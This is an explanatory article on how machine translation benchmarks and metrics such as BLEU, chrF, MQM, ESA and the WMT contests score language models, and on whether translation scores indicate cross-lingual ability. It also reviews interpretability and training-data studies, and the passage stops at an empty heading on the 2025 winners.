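# What machine translation benchmarks show about how well language models generalise across languages

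## How translation by language models is tested and scored

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, most of it in English and a few dozen other widely used languages. Such models can also translate, and developers often compare them by having them translate the same passages between many pairs of languages. A machine translation benchmark is a fixed set of passages and a rule for scoring the translations numerically. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, from its years as a workshop) runs the best-known contest of this kind and has compared translation systems since 2006.

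People also use translation scores as evidence of cross-lingual generalisation, the extent to which an ability that a model shows in some languages also holds in others. They are especially interested in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Tests of reasoning or factual knowledge cover far fewer languages than translation tests do, so for many low-resource languages a translation score is one of the few figures available. The conclusions anyone can draw from that score depend first on how it was produced.

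### One test item from start to finish

A short German notice, invented for illustration, reads, "Die Brücke ist gesperrt. Fußgänger dürfen sie aber seit Montag wieder benutzen." A professional translator translates it as, "The bridge is closed. Since Monday, however, pedestrians have been allowed to use it again." This human version is called the reference translation. German to English and English to German are separate directions, and a model can do well in one and badly in the other.

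The model receives the German text inside a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of open-weight translation models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), prints such a prompt in full. The prompt instructs the model to act as a professional translator between two named languages, to convey the meaning and nuances of the original in correct and culturally fitting language, and to give the translation "without any additional explanations or commentary". The last instruction is there because a scoring program would treat an opening remark as part of the translation.

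The model then writes its answer piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable piece, so a second run should give the same text. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used temperature 0 and the same script for every language model they tested. They asked for whole documents at once, and went paragraph by paragraph only where a model failed to return the document with its paragraph breaks intact. Small models often failed. Llama-3.1-8B handled only 27.1% of the material as whole documents, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4.1.

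Suppose the model translates the notice as "The bridge is shut. However, since Monday cyclists are allowed to using it again." A metric or a human annotator gives this segment a score. A segment is the stretch of text that receives one score, which is a sentence in some test sets and a paragraph or more in others. The average over all segments is the model's score for German to English, and the average over all translation directions is the main figure reported.

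Google's report shows how much an average score can hide differences between languages. On a test set with 55 translation directions out of English, the 27-billion-parameter version of the general-purpose model Gemma 3 averaged 4.04 on a metric where lower is better. The specialised TranslateGemma of the same size averaged 3.09. Gemma 3's scores for individual languages included 1.63 for German, 5.92 for Swahili and 8.31 for Icelandic. TranslateGemma improved on Gemma 3 in all 55 directions, but its score for Icelandic, 5.69, was still much worse than Gemma 3's score for German.

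### Scores from shared words and characters

Overlap metrics are the oldest family of automatic score. They count the words or characters that an output shares with the reference. BLEU, which dates from 2002, works with n-grams, meaning runs of *n* consecutive words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with no n-gram counted more often than the reference contains it. Then

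$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP is a brevity penalty, meant to stop a system from scoring well by outputting only the few words most likely to match the reference. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is $e^{1-r/c}$, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the output. Authors usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

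In the first sentence of the notice, the output is "The bridge is shut." and the reference is "The bridge is closed." If the full stop counts as a word, four of the five single words match, two of the four pairs, one of the three triples, and neither of the two runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions, so the score is zero even though the translation is faultless. BLEU programs therefore add up the counts over a whole test set before multiplying. BLEU also treats a word with one wrong ending as a complete miss, which lowers scores considerably in languages such as Finnish or Turkish that build long words out of many parts.

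The metric chrF uses characters instead of words and ignores the spaces between them. It takes runs of one to six characters. Precision, *P*, is the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference, and recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, each averaged over the six lengths. The usual formula gives recall more influence than precision:

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

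For the same two sentences the counts are as follows.

| Length of run | Shared | In the output | In the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 13 |

Dividing the number of shared runs by the number in the output and averaging gives *P* = 0.644. Dividing by the number in the reference instead gives *R* = 0.561, and the formula yields a chrF of 57.6. The output "The bridge is not closed." would score 79.4 despite meaning the opposite of the reference, because it keeps every letter of the reference and adds only three. Overlap measures resemblance to one wording, and it tracks meaning only on average, over many segments.

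A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of words. Neither version needs training, so both work in any language that has a reference translation. At WMT25 the organisers relied on chrF++ alone for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, because nobody had established that the newer metrics were reliable for these languages.

### Learned metrics and LLM judges

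A learned metric is a neural network trained on translations that people have rated, so that it can predict the rating of a new one. MetricX predicts a penalty from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The COMET metrics, including COMET22 and xCOMET, give better translations higher scores, usually on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Most of these metrics use the source, the output and the reference. Scoring a translation without a reference, as the learned metric CometKiwi does, is called quality estimation. This method works where no reference exists, and a poor reference cannot distort the score.

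An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare a translation with its source text and either find errors or give a score. With GEMBA-ESA, the judging prompt at WMT25, the model gives a score out of 100. The organisers ran the prompt on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, without reference translations. They named the target language in the prompt because metrics that don't use a reference can score fluent text highly even when it is in the wrong language.

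These scores use different scales, as a few figures for English to Egyptian Arabic from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) show. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a specialised translation system with seven billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a closed model, available to outsiders only through its owner's service, and Mistral-7B is a small general-purpose open-weight model. The organisers put a minus sign before MetricX scores so that a higher score is better on every metric.

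| Metric | Family | Best possible | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | learned, with reference | 0 | −5.7 | −7.6 | −18.4 |
| xCOMET | learned, with reference | 1 | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.157 |
| CometKiwi | learned, no reference | 1 | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.262 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 100 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 23.2 |
| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | LLM judge | 100 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 27.9 |

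Mistral-7B scored far below the other two systems on all five metrics. The learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both judges ranked Gemini first.

The organisers combined the five metrics, which use different scales, into a single score called AutoRank. For each metric, they subtract the median score of all systems and divide by the distance between the best score and the 25th percentile. If they used the worst score instead of the 25th percentile, one broken system could make the differences between the others look small. They then average the results with equal weight and rescale them so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets *N*, the number of systems. In Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT received 1.0, Gemini 5.6 and Mistral-7B 37.0. The same translations would get a different AutoRank if they were compared with different systems, so values from two years or two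 languages are not comparable.

### How people score translations

Every automatic score is a substitute for human judgement, which is slow and expensive. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found that 55 had no human evaluation. Most human evaluations now use one of two protocols.

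The older is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). Professional translators mark every error in the output and label its category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and its severity. The score is the sum of the penalties for these errors, rather than an overall grade assigned by a translator. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to the general framework, sets the default penalties at 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for the top level, which most users call critical.

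In the output for the bridge notice, "cyclists" in place of "pedestrians" changes who may cross, so it is a major error and adds 5 penalty points. The tense of "are allowed" and the grammar of "to using" are minor errors that add 1 point each, for a total of 7. The word "shut", which sharply lowered the BLEU score, adds no points. If a translation had "pedestrians" right but described the bridge as open, that error might count as critical and add 25 points, since someone could drive onto the bridge. With the same two minor errors, the total would be 27.

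WMT uses a slightly different version of MQM, which comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021). They dropped the critical level because they expected annotators to disagree about the boundary between major and critical errors. They kept the 25-point penalty for segments too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors, cut the penalty for minor punctuation errors to 0.1, and limited annotators to five errors per segment, so a segment's score runs from 0 to 25. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart.

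The study also showed that the choice of protocol can change how translations rank. Freitag and colleagues took ten English-to-German translations from WMT's 2020 contest, three of them by people, and had professionals annotate them. The three human translations ranked first, second and third. In the contest's own ratings, where researchers and translators scored segments from 0 to 100, one of those three had ranked last of the ten.

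MQM needs trained annotators, who are hard to find for many languages. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a cheaper protocol, known as ESA. Annotators mark errors as minor or major without categorising them, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. In one of the published examples, the German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used a verb for typing something in, and the annotator gave it 70. A translation that changed "chard" to "lard" in a sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard got 17.

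Asking for a score directly also avoids the problem that penalty sums grow with the length of a text, so that a passage printed twice gets twice the penalty. To test whether this shortcut loses anything, ESA's developers had annotators re-score 13 English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 contest and compared the results with the contest's own MQM ratings. ESA put 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs of systems in the same order, as did a repeat of MQM with new annotators. The two MQM groups agreed much less on absolute scores, with the new annotators marking 0.53 errors per segment and the original ones 3.37. An MQM or ESA score therefore means little outside the group of annotators who produced it, but different groups rank the systems in a fairly similar order. WMT25 used ESA for nearly all the language directions that people judged, and MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese.

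### The main test sets

Most published comparisons use a handful of test sets, which differ in age, text length and, less obviously, the language the texts were first written in.

| Test set | Source texts | Languages | Unit of text | Original language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | about 3,000 sentences from Wikimedia sites | about 200 | sentence | English |
| FLORES+ | the same, with corrections and added languages | over 200 | sentence | English |
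| NTREX-128 | news from WMT's 2019 test set | English into 128 | sentence | English |
| WMT25 | new texts, mostly from early 2025 | 30 pairs | about a paragraph, within documents | English, Czech or Japanese |
| WMT24++ | the English texts of WMT24 | English into 55 | paragraph or post, within documents | English |

Researchers at Meta released FLORES-200 in 2022. Professional translators translated every sentence into every language in the set, so it can test translation between any two of them, in close to 40,000 directions. The Open Language Data Initiative, a volunteer project, now maintains it as FLORES+ and invites contributions. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) reports eight accepted submissions in one year, seven of which extended or revised existing data sets. NTREX-128, from Microsoft, is a similar set built from news articles.

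Only the English side of these sets is original writing. A test from Hausa to Hindi on FLORES starts from a Hausa translation of an English sentence and compares the output with a Hindi translation of the same English sentence. Translated text tends to be plainer than original text and to keep traces of the language it came from, which translators call translationese. Using such text as the source can distort a test, so WMT uses only texts originally written in the source language. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the conference also collects new texts each year because recent texts are less likely to be in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

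Using fresh texts limits how many languages WMT can cover. WMT24 had 11 language pairs, and WMT25 had 30, half of them with human evaluation. The texts come from news sites, social media, amateur fiction and automatic transcripts of videos, with roughly 9,000 words per domain in 2025. That year the organisers also began to select difficult texts. For news, speech and social media, they kept the documents that a model, given only the source text, predicted systems would translate worst. WMT24++ compromises between freshness and breadth by reusing the English texts from WMT24 and adding translations into many more languages, for a total of 55.

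Human translators write the reference translations, which vary in quality. The WMT24 organisers checked the agencies' translations with an LLM judge, and the Russian and Hindi ones scored lowest. The Russian supplier improved its work after seeing the scores. The Hindi supplier insisted that its translations were flawless, but human annotators later placed them in the third group of the ranking, behind several machine translation systems. WMT (2026) planned to use no references for many language pairs in the 2026 contest.

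### Two senses of "one-shot"

A "shot" is an example in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions and the text to translate, a one-shot prompt adds one example translation, and a few-shot prompt adds several. WMT25 used a zero-shot prompt. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) gives results for the Gemma models on WMT24++ with eight examples in the prompt. Google's own results for Gemma on that test set used a zero-shot prompt, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

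"Single comparison" is a safer name than "one-shot comparison" for a ranking of models from one prompt, one test set, one metric and one run, because "one-shot" also describes a prompt that contains one example translation. A table of zero-shot results is often a single comparison, and a careful study could run a one-shot prompt on ten test sets.

Whoever makes a single comparison settles at least six things, often without saying so.

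1. The prompt. Google advises users to keep the exact wording on which it trained TranslateGemma. The WMT25 organisers concede that their common prompt may have put models tuned to particular translation instructions, such as EuroLLM, at a disadvantage.
2. Decoding, which covers temperature, the amount of text per request, and whether the model may reason before it answers. At WMT25 Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned and produced 16.4 million tokens (pieces of text) of output. The organisers had switched reasoning off in the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, which produced 3.4 million.
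3. The test set. *OpenWHO* (2025), a paper on health translation in low-resource languages, also reports averages for five languages on WMT24++. On the news texts NLLB-200, a translation-only model from Meta, beat the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 by 53.6 to 51.4 in chrF++. On the literary texts DeepSeek-V3 won by 46.9 to 43.0.
4. The languages. An average over 55 languages that have professional translators and a written standard is not an average over the world's languages, and it can rise while the weakest ones stand still.
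5. The metric. By xCOMET Shy-hunyuan-MT is ahead of Gemini in Egyptian Arabic, and by either LLM judge it is behind.
6. The weighting. In WMT24's English texts, social media posts made up 26% of the words but 53% of the segments, because each post or line was a segment of its own. A plain average over segments gives those posts more than half the say; an average over domains gives them a quarter.

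## Why translation might measure ability across languages, and why it might not

Even a ranking of models that held up across prompts, test sets, metrics and repeated runs would only show how well they translate. Many people who consult such a ranking want to know whether a model can do other things, such as answer a question in Hausa or summarise a court notice in Nepali. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) count fewer than 30 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages as having comprehensive benchmarks that don't rely on machine translation. For the rest, they propose translation as a cheap first test of wider ability.

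### Three claims in one inference

The inference that a model is capable in a language because it translates that language well depends on three claims, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

| Claim | Example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language claim: scores in tested languages carry over to untested ones | Good results in 55 languages imply a good result in a 56th | Results in the tested languages predict results in languages left out of the test | Results collapse in languages with a different script or little training text |
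| Direction claim: a score in one direction carries over to the reverse | Good Hausa to English implies good English to Hausa | Training in one direction also improves the reverse | Training in one direction leaves the reverse no better, or worse |
| Task claim: translation scores carry over to other tasks | Good translation from Hausa implies correct answers to questions in Hausa | A change in training that moves translation scores moves the others too | Translation scores change sharply while the others stay where they were |

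The most informative evidence comes from experiments that train several models that differ in only one way. These experiments are expensive, so nearly all use models with about one billion parameters, far smaller than the models people rank.

### Shared representations inside models

Translation plausibly measures a general ability because it needs both comprehension and generation. To translate "The bank was steep" into a language with separate words for a riverbank and a financial bank, a model has to work out which one is meant, then write a grammatical sentence in the other language. Question answering and summarising need the same two abilities. If a model represented meaning the same way across all its languages and tasks, a translation score would partly measure how well each language connects to that shared representation.

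Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have looked for such a form. A language model represents text as numbers and transforms them through a series of layers. Normally, it converts only the last layer's numbers into a word. The logit lens applies this conversion to an earlier layer to show the word the model would output if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens on Llama-2, a family of open-weight models whose training text was 89.7% English. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" to translate. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. Wendler and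 colleagues preferred the interpretation that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, which is a weaker claim than saying the model translates into English and then out again.

Later work suggests that a shared middle doesn't depend on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with the English share ranging from 90% down to 20%, and one more model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese alone. They then trained a second network to break each layer's activity into features, components that each respond to a particular kind of input. For every feature they computed the share $p_l$ of its active text sequences that came from each language *l*, and from these the entropy

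$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

rescaled to run from 0 (active in one language only) to 1 (equally active in all). In the 12-layer models, entropy was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the mixture of languages. The model without English followed the same curve. Models with only four layers did not.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar arrangement in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the apparently multilingual parts of the mechanism, 20 were active for all three prompts. The researchers then suppressed the features for "antonym" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. With similar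 interventions, they could replace "small" with "hot", or change the language of the answer while keeping its meaning. The synonym swap needed about four times the features' normal strength to take effect, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

The same researchers compared whole paragraphs with their translations, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for pairs without a common alphabet, such as English and Chinese. English was still the default output language. In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that overlap grows with the length of the text. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the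 first sentences did, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. If that holds generally, single-sentence tests may measure models when their representations are less shared across languages than they would be in a longer document.

Shared features support the task claim only if they help a model perform tasks. The best evidence that they do comes from Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They trained 21 models further on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, tested them in up to nine other languages, and compared the results with four measures of sharing. One measure is how often a text's five nearest neighbours in the model's internal space are in other languages. Its rank correlation with the test results was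 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the association remained after they controlled for model size and family. A more established measure, centered kernel alignment, had no association with the test results, so the choice of measure matters as much here as it does in scoring translations. The study also covered only widely written languages, ten including English.

How much a model shares concepts across languages depends on its training data. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measures how much the concepts activated by English sentences and their Mandarin translations overlap, compared with those activated by randomly matched sentences. The translations overlapped barely more than the random matches in GPT-2, a mainly English model, but the difference was larger in Llama and Qwen models. Sharing is also incomplete. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares 40 models trained on English alone or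 on English and one other language. In all 32 comparisons, adding the second language shifted the internal position of English concepts more than changing the random starting point did. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that languages were largely separable across 28 bilingual contrasts in three models, and that the exceptions followed linguistic similarity. A good score in Spanish is therefore probably better evidence of ability in Portuguese than in Khmer.

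Even when languages share a model's middle layers, the model can still perform much better in some languages than in others. When Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the last layers, where it turns meaning back into words. Arabic had an additional problem because the tokenizer split many Arabic words into fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble.

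### Translated text in the training data

Models could also learn translation as a separate skill, from examples. Developers of early large language models did not deliberately include translated text in the training data, but the web contains a lot of it. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, measured how much was in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They looked for passages that combined English with any of 44 other languages, then searched those passages for sentences that were translations of each other.

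About 1.4% of the passages in PaLM's training data were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair. This came to more than 30 million pairs, with thousands for each of the 44 languages and over a million for the most common ones. Some pairs were formatted like a typical test prompt, with the name of a language and a colon before the sentence. PaLM had therefore been trained on examples of translation even when it was tested with a zero-shot prompt, which contains none.

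To find out whether the translation pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained new models with one and eight billion parameters, with and without the text that contained them. This text made up 0.5% of the training examples, and in the models trained without it, they replaced it with other bilingual text. For French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with a zero-shot prompt, removing the pairs lowered the smaller model's BLEU score from 12.5 to 5.1 and the larger model's from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model's smaller loss suggests that scale reduces the need for ready-made translations, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. With nearly all non-English text removed, the larger model still scored 17.3 on those four languages, but it could translate only from languages in the Latin script. That result counts against the claim that translation shows ability across languages,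 at least across different scripts.

Those experiments measured only translation, but Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) also measured other abilities in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. When they removed every bilingual document, about 2% of the total, average BLEU fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2, while restoring documents that merely mix languages raised it to 12.4. Scores for reasoning and language understanding hardly changed in any of these versions.

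Part of the loss came from failing to write in the requested language. When asked for German, the model trained without bilingual documents produced it only 43.6% of the time and mostly repeated the English. When it did write German, it often lost detail, for example by turning "kids" into the German word for "family". Shao and colleagues also tested how often the nearest match to a sentence or word in another language, in the models' internal representations, was its translation. In the middle layer, removing the bilingual documents reduced correct matches only from 93.7% to 92.5% for sentences, but from 68.7% to 55.1% for single words. Text in each language on its own was enough to align the general meaning of sentences, but exact word choice depended on seeing translations. A model can therefore have both shared representations and a separately learned translation skill.

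In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same documents and changed only how the documents were arranged. For one version they kept English documents and their French or Swahili translations as separate items, and for another they joined each document to its translation. They also switched some models from one arrangement to the other partway through training.

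Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) tested the direction claim in *Just Go Parallel*. They gave a mostly English model with 1.1 billion parameters a final round of training on translated sentence pairs. A model trained only on English-to-Indonesian pairs in this round scored 44.19 BLEU in that direction and 0.07 in the reverse. Five examples in the prompt raised the reverse score only to 0.14, while a model without any added pairs scored 1.52 in the reverse direction. Training on pairs in every direction gave scores of about 35 both ways.

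The three studies make it possible to compare models that differ greatly in translation and see how they did on other tasks.

| Study | Models compared | BLEU | Other tasks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | with and without bilingual documents | 22.3 and 9.8 | 37.1 and 37.4 (choosing how a passage continues, in German, Spanish and French) |
| Huang and colleagues, French | separate and joined documents, after 80 billion tokens | 17.79 and 0.24 | 45.88 and 45.77 (six tasks in both languages) |
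| Huang and colleagues, Swahili | joined then separate, and separate then joined | 13.18 and 1.54 | 50.11 and 50.11 (four tasks in both languages) |
| Qorib and colleagues | trained only from Indonesian, and only into Indonesian | 41.91 and 0.07 (Indonesian to English) | 55.87 and 55.34 (common sense in Indonesian) |

This is strong evidence against the task claim in its simplest form, because a model's translation score can collapse while its other scores stay the same. But some of the other tests could hardly have shown a loss. In Shao and colleagues' yes-or-no test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, all their models scored between 48% and 54% outside English, about the same as guessing. The score of 0.24 in French was also temporary. By 100 billion tokens, the model trained on joined documents had overtaken the other one in translation, so earlier it had probably stopped responding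 to the prompt with a translation rather than lost its French. In the Swahili comparison, the averages were equal, but the better translator scored 1.7 points higher on the tasks in Swahili and lower on those in English.

Translated pairs can also improve other abilities. In Qorib and colleagues' experiments, models got their best common-sense scores in Chinese and Indonesian when training ended with translated pairs in all directions. They scored lower when the same sentences were spread through the training data with none placed next to its translation. The rest of the training text was only 0.19% Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese, whereas half of the text used to train Shao and colleagues' models was in a language other than English. Pairs may help with other tasks mainly when a model has little other text in a language. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

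### Solving a task without expressing the answer

A model might understand a question, find the answer and still fail to put it into the right language. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that this failure causes much of the poor text that models produce in less common languages. In their view, the middle layers solve the task largely without regard to the output language, and the last few layers translate the result.

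They tested the idea on single words, using the logit lens and two open-weight models with eight billion parameters each, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1. The models translated 400 concepts from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, 108 language pairs in all. Bafna and colleagues counted a word as solved internally if any layer before the last yielded a correct equivalent in any language other than the source. They then calculated how much of the total failure arose after that point:

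$$\text{translation loss proportion} = \frac{\text{solved internally} - \text{correct in the output}}{\text{wrong in the output}}$$

If a model solves 70 of 100 words internally but gets only 30 right in its output, then 40 of its 70 errors, or 57%, are on words it solved internally. In the experiment, this figure exceeded 50% for 65% of the language pairs with Aya-23 and for 78% with Llama 3.1. It reached 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi with Llama 3.1.

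A low-resource source language caused a different kind of failure. Aya-23, which does not officially support Telugu, solved only about a quarter of the Telugu words internally, so most of its errors came from not understanding the input. Translation from a low-resource language mainly tests whether the model understands it, while translation into it mainly tests whether the model can write it. This difference is a reason to doubt the direction claim, separate from which language pairs a model saw in training.

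If the hypothesis holds beyond single words, translation into a language and translation from it should also predict performance on different tasks. A multiple-choice exam in Marathi requires a model to read Marathi but not write it, so translation from Marathi should better predict the model's score. Translation into Marathi should better predict how well the model writes a letter or a medical explanation in the language. Averaging the scores for both directions would make this difference harder to see.

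It is uncertain whether it does hold. With a single word, "solving the task" means little more than recognising the word, and it is much harder to say what a half-finished summary or argument would look like in a middle layer. Counting a word as solved when the right answer appears in any layer, in almost any language, is also generous. The solving and translation stages weren't fully separate either, since the share of Spanish words Aya-23 solved internally was 32.9 percentage points higher when the target was English than when it was Amharic. In a smaller trial on four language pairs, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved about as many words internally as the smaller one and expressed more of them correctly, but translation still accounted for a large share of its failures.

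### Training data as a common cause

Scores on translation and on other tasks can rise and fall together across languages even if neither ability contributes to the other. Models see far more French than Khmer, so they have more chances to learn French grammar, facts written in French, and translations between French and English. In PaLM's training data, Briakou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.938 between the number of passages in a language and the number of passages with translations.

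Suppose that translation (*T*) and question answering (*Q*) are completely separate skills, but that each has a correlation of 0.9 across languages with the amount of training text (*D*). If nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The partial correlation removes the part that the common cause explains, assuming that the relationships are linear:

$$r_{TQ \cdot D} = \frac{r_{TQ} - r_{TD}\, r_{QD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TD}^2)(1-r_{QD}^2)}}$$

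An observed correlation of 0.81 then gives a partial correlation of zero. An observed 0.89 gives 0.42, so some connection between the two skills remains, but it is much weaker than the raw correlation. Issaka and colleagues report strong raw correlations for most of the combinations they tested, but they did not control for the amount of text per language. This is hard to control for because developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how much text they used in each language.

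Comparisons between models have a similar problem, since larger models tend to do better at everything. Holmström and colleagues controlled for this when they studied shared representations, but translation scores are usually reported without that control.

Translation scores can help predict performance on other tasks even if both depend on a common cause, such as the amount of training data in a language. Someone choosing a language in which to deploy a general-purpose model may reasonably expect it to do worse at most tasks in languages it translates badly. The prediction becomes unreliable when developers improve translation on its own. For example, TranslateGemma outperformed Gemma 3 in 55 languages because it was trained for translation, which is no reason to expect better answers to medical or legal questions in those languages. A ranking that mixes translation specialists with general-purpose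 models is therefore weaker evidence about other tasks than a comparison of languages within one general-purpose model. Languages almost absent from the training data, including one that models have had to translate with the help of a grammar book in the prompt, offer another way to separate translation from other skills, because the common cause has little effect there.

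## Contests judged by people: WMT, 2024 to 2026

WMT's general translation task ranks models built for translation alongside general-purpose models, by human judgement. It uses new texts each year. The human judgements are some of the best evidence on whether the model that translates best into one language also translates best into others, and researchers routinely use them to check automatic scores.

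### From source texts to clusters

The ranking depends on fairly few texts. For 2025, Kocmi and colleagues took the English news texts from 14 opinion articles, the social media posts from nine Mastodon threads, and the speech from 62 video clips of 30 to 50 seconds. All the fiction came from the first two chapters of one amateur story, so a system's literary score measures how well it translated a single writer.

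Teams receive whole documents and send back translations. The organisers add translations from well-known language models and online services. In 2025, teams submitted 36 of the 60 systems. The other 24 were 20 language models, the translation-only model NLLB-200, and three online services listed under code names such as ONLINE-B. Systems in the constrained track may have at most 20 billion parameters, and their developers must release the weights. These systems compete only with each other for the track's title, but the overall ranking includes them too.

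Nearly all the 2025 teams used language models. Most did further training on an existing open-weight model, usually Qwen, EuroLLM or Gemma. Some also had the model write several translations of each passage and used a metric to pick one. The systems the organisers added translated everything once, with the same general prompt. A submitted system can therefore beat a general-purpose model through extra work at translation time, better knowledge of the language, or both.

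Because people could not judge everything, the organisers used automatic scores to choose about 18 systems for each of the 16 pairs with human evaluation, reserving the first eight places for the constrained track. They then selected the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most, because annotators learn little about which system is better from near-identical translations. This selection makes the ranking more efficient, but it probably also makes the differences between systems larger than they would be on ordinary text.

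The annotators varied by language. Microsoft's professional translators and linguists judged English to Chinese and Japanese, translators with 3 to 25 years' experience judged Icelandic, and a paid expert crowd judged six other languages, including Russian and Maasai. Cohere employees judged English to Italian, where three Cohere models finished fifth, seventh and fifteenth. For speech, annotators compared the translation with the original video, but many systems had worked from an automatic transcript that contained errors.

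Each system's score is its average over all segments. The organisers compare systems two at a time with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to find out which differences could be due to chance. The test ranks the differences between the two systems' scores on each segment from smallest to largest, then adds up the ranks of the segments each system wins. Suppose system A wins three segments by 8, 5 and 1 points and loses two by 3 and 2. A's ranks are 5, 4 and 1, which total 10, and B's are 3 and 2, which total 5. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven five times in eight, so these five segments don't show that A is better. The organisers treat a difference as real if chance would produce a split at least as uneven less than 5% of the time.

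A system's rank range starts at its place in the ranking by average score and extends up and down until it reaches a significantly different system. A cluster is a group of systems whose ranges don't overlap with the range of any system outside the group. In English to Italian, the top four systems scored between 78.7 and 79.4, all had the range 1–4, and formed the top cluster.

Systems in the same cluster can differ in quality, because ranges can overlap in a chain. The third cluster in English to Russian has 14 members, with scores from 78.2 down to 61.7. Systems with nearly equal scores can also fall in different clusters. In English to Chinese, Algharb was alone in the top cluster with 88.4, although the next system had 88.2. The signed-rank test depends on how consistently one system beats another, so it can separate systems whose averages are very close.

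### The 2024 contest

In 2024 the organisers evaluated eight large language models alongside the submitted systems and used ESA for the first time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model that Anthropic built for general use rather than for translation, finished in the top cluster for most of the 11 language pairs.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares several human evaluation protocols on part of the 2024 material and finds that they rank the systems inconsistently, which suggests caution about the exact order. When annotators judged accuracy separately, machine systems scored above the human reference. The smaller sample made it harder to tell systems apart, but the full set of contest ratings would have added only one more cluster, separating the human translation from the machine translations.

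### Winners in 2025

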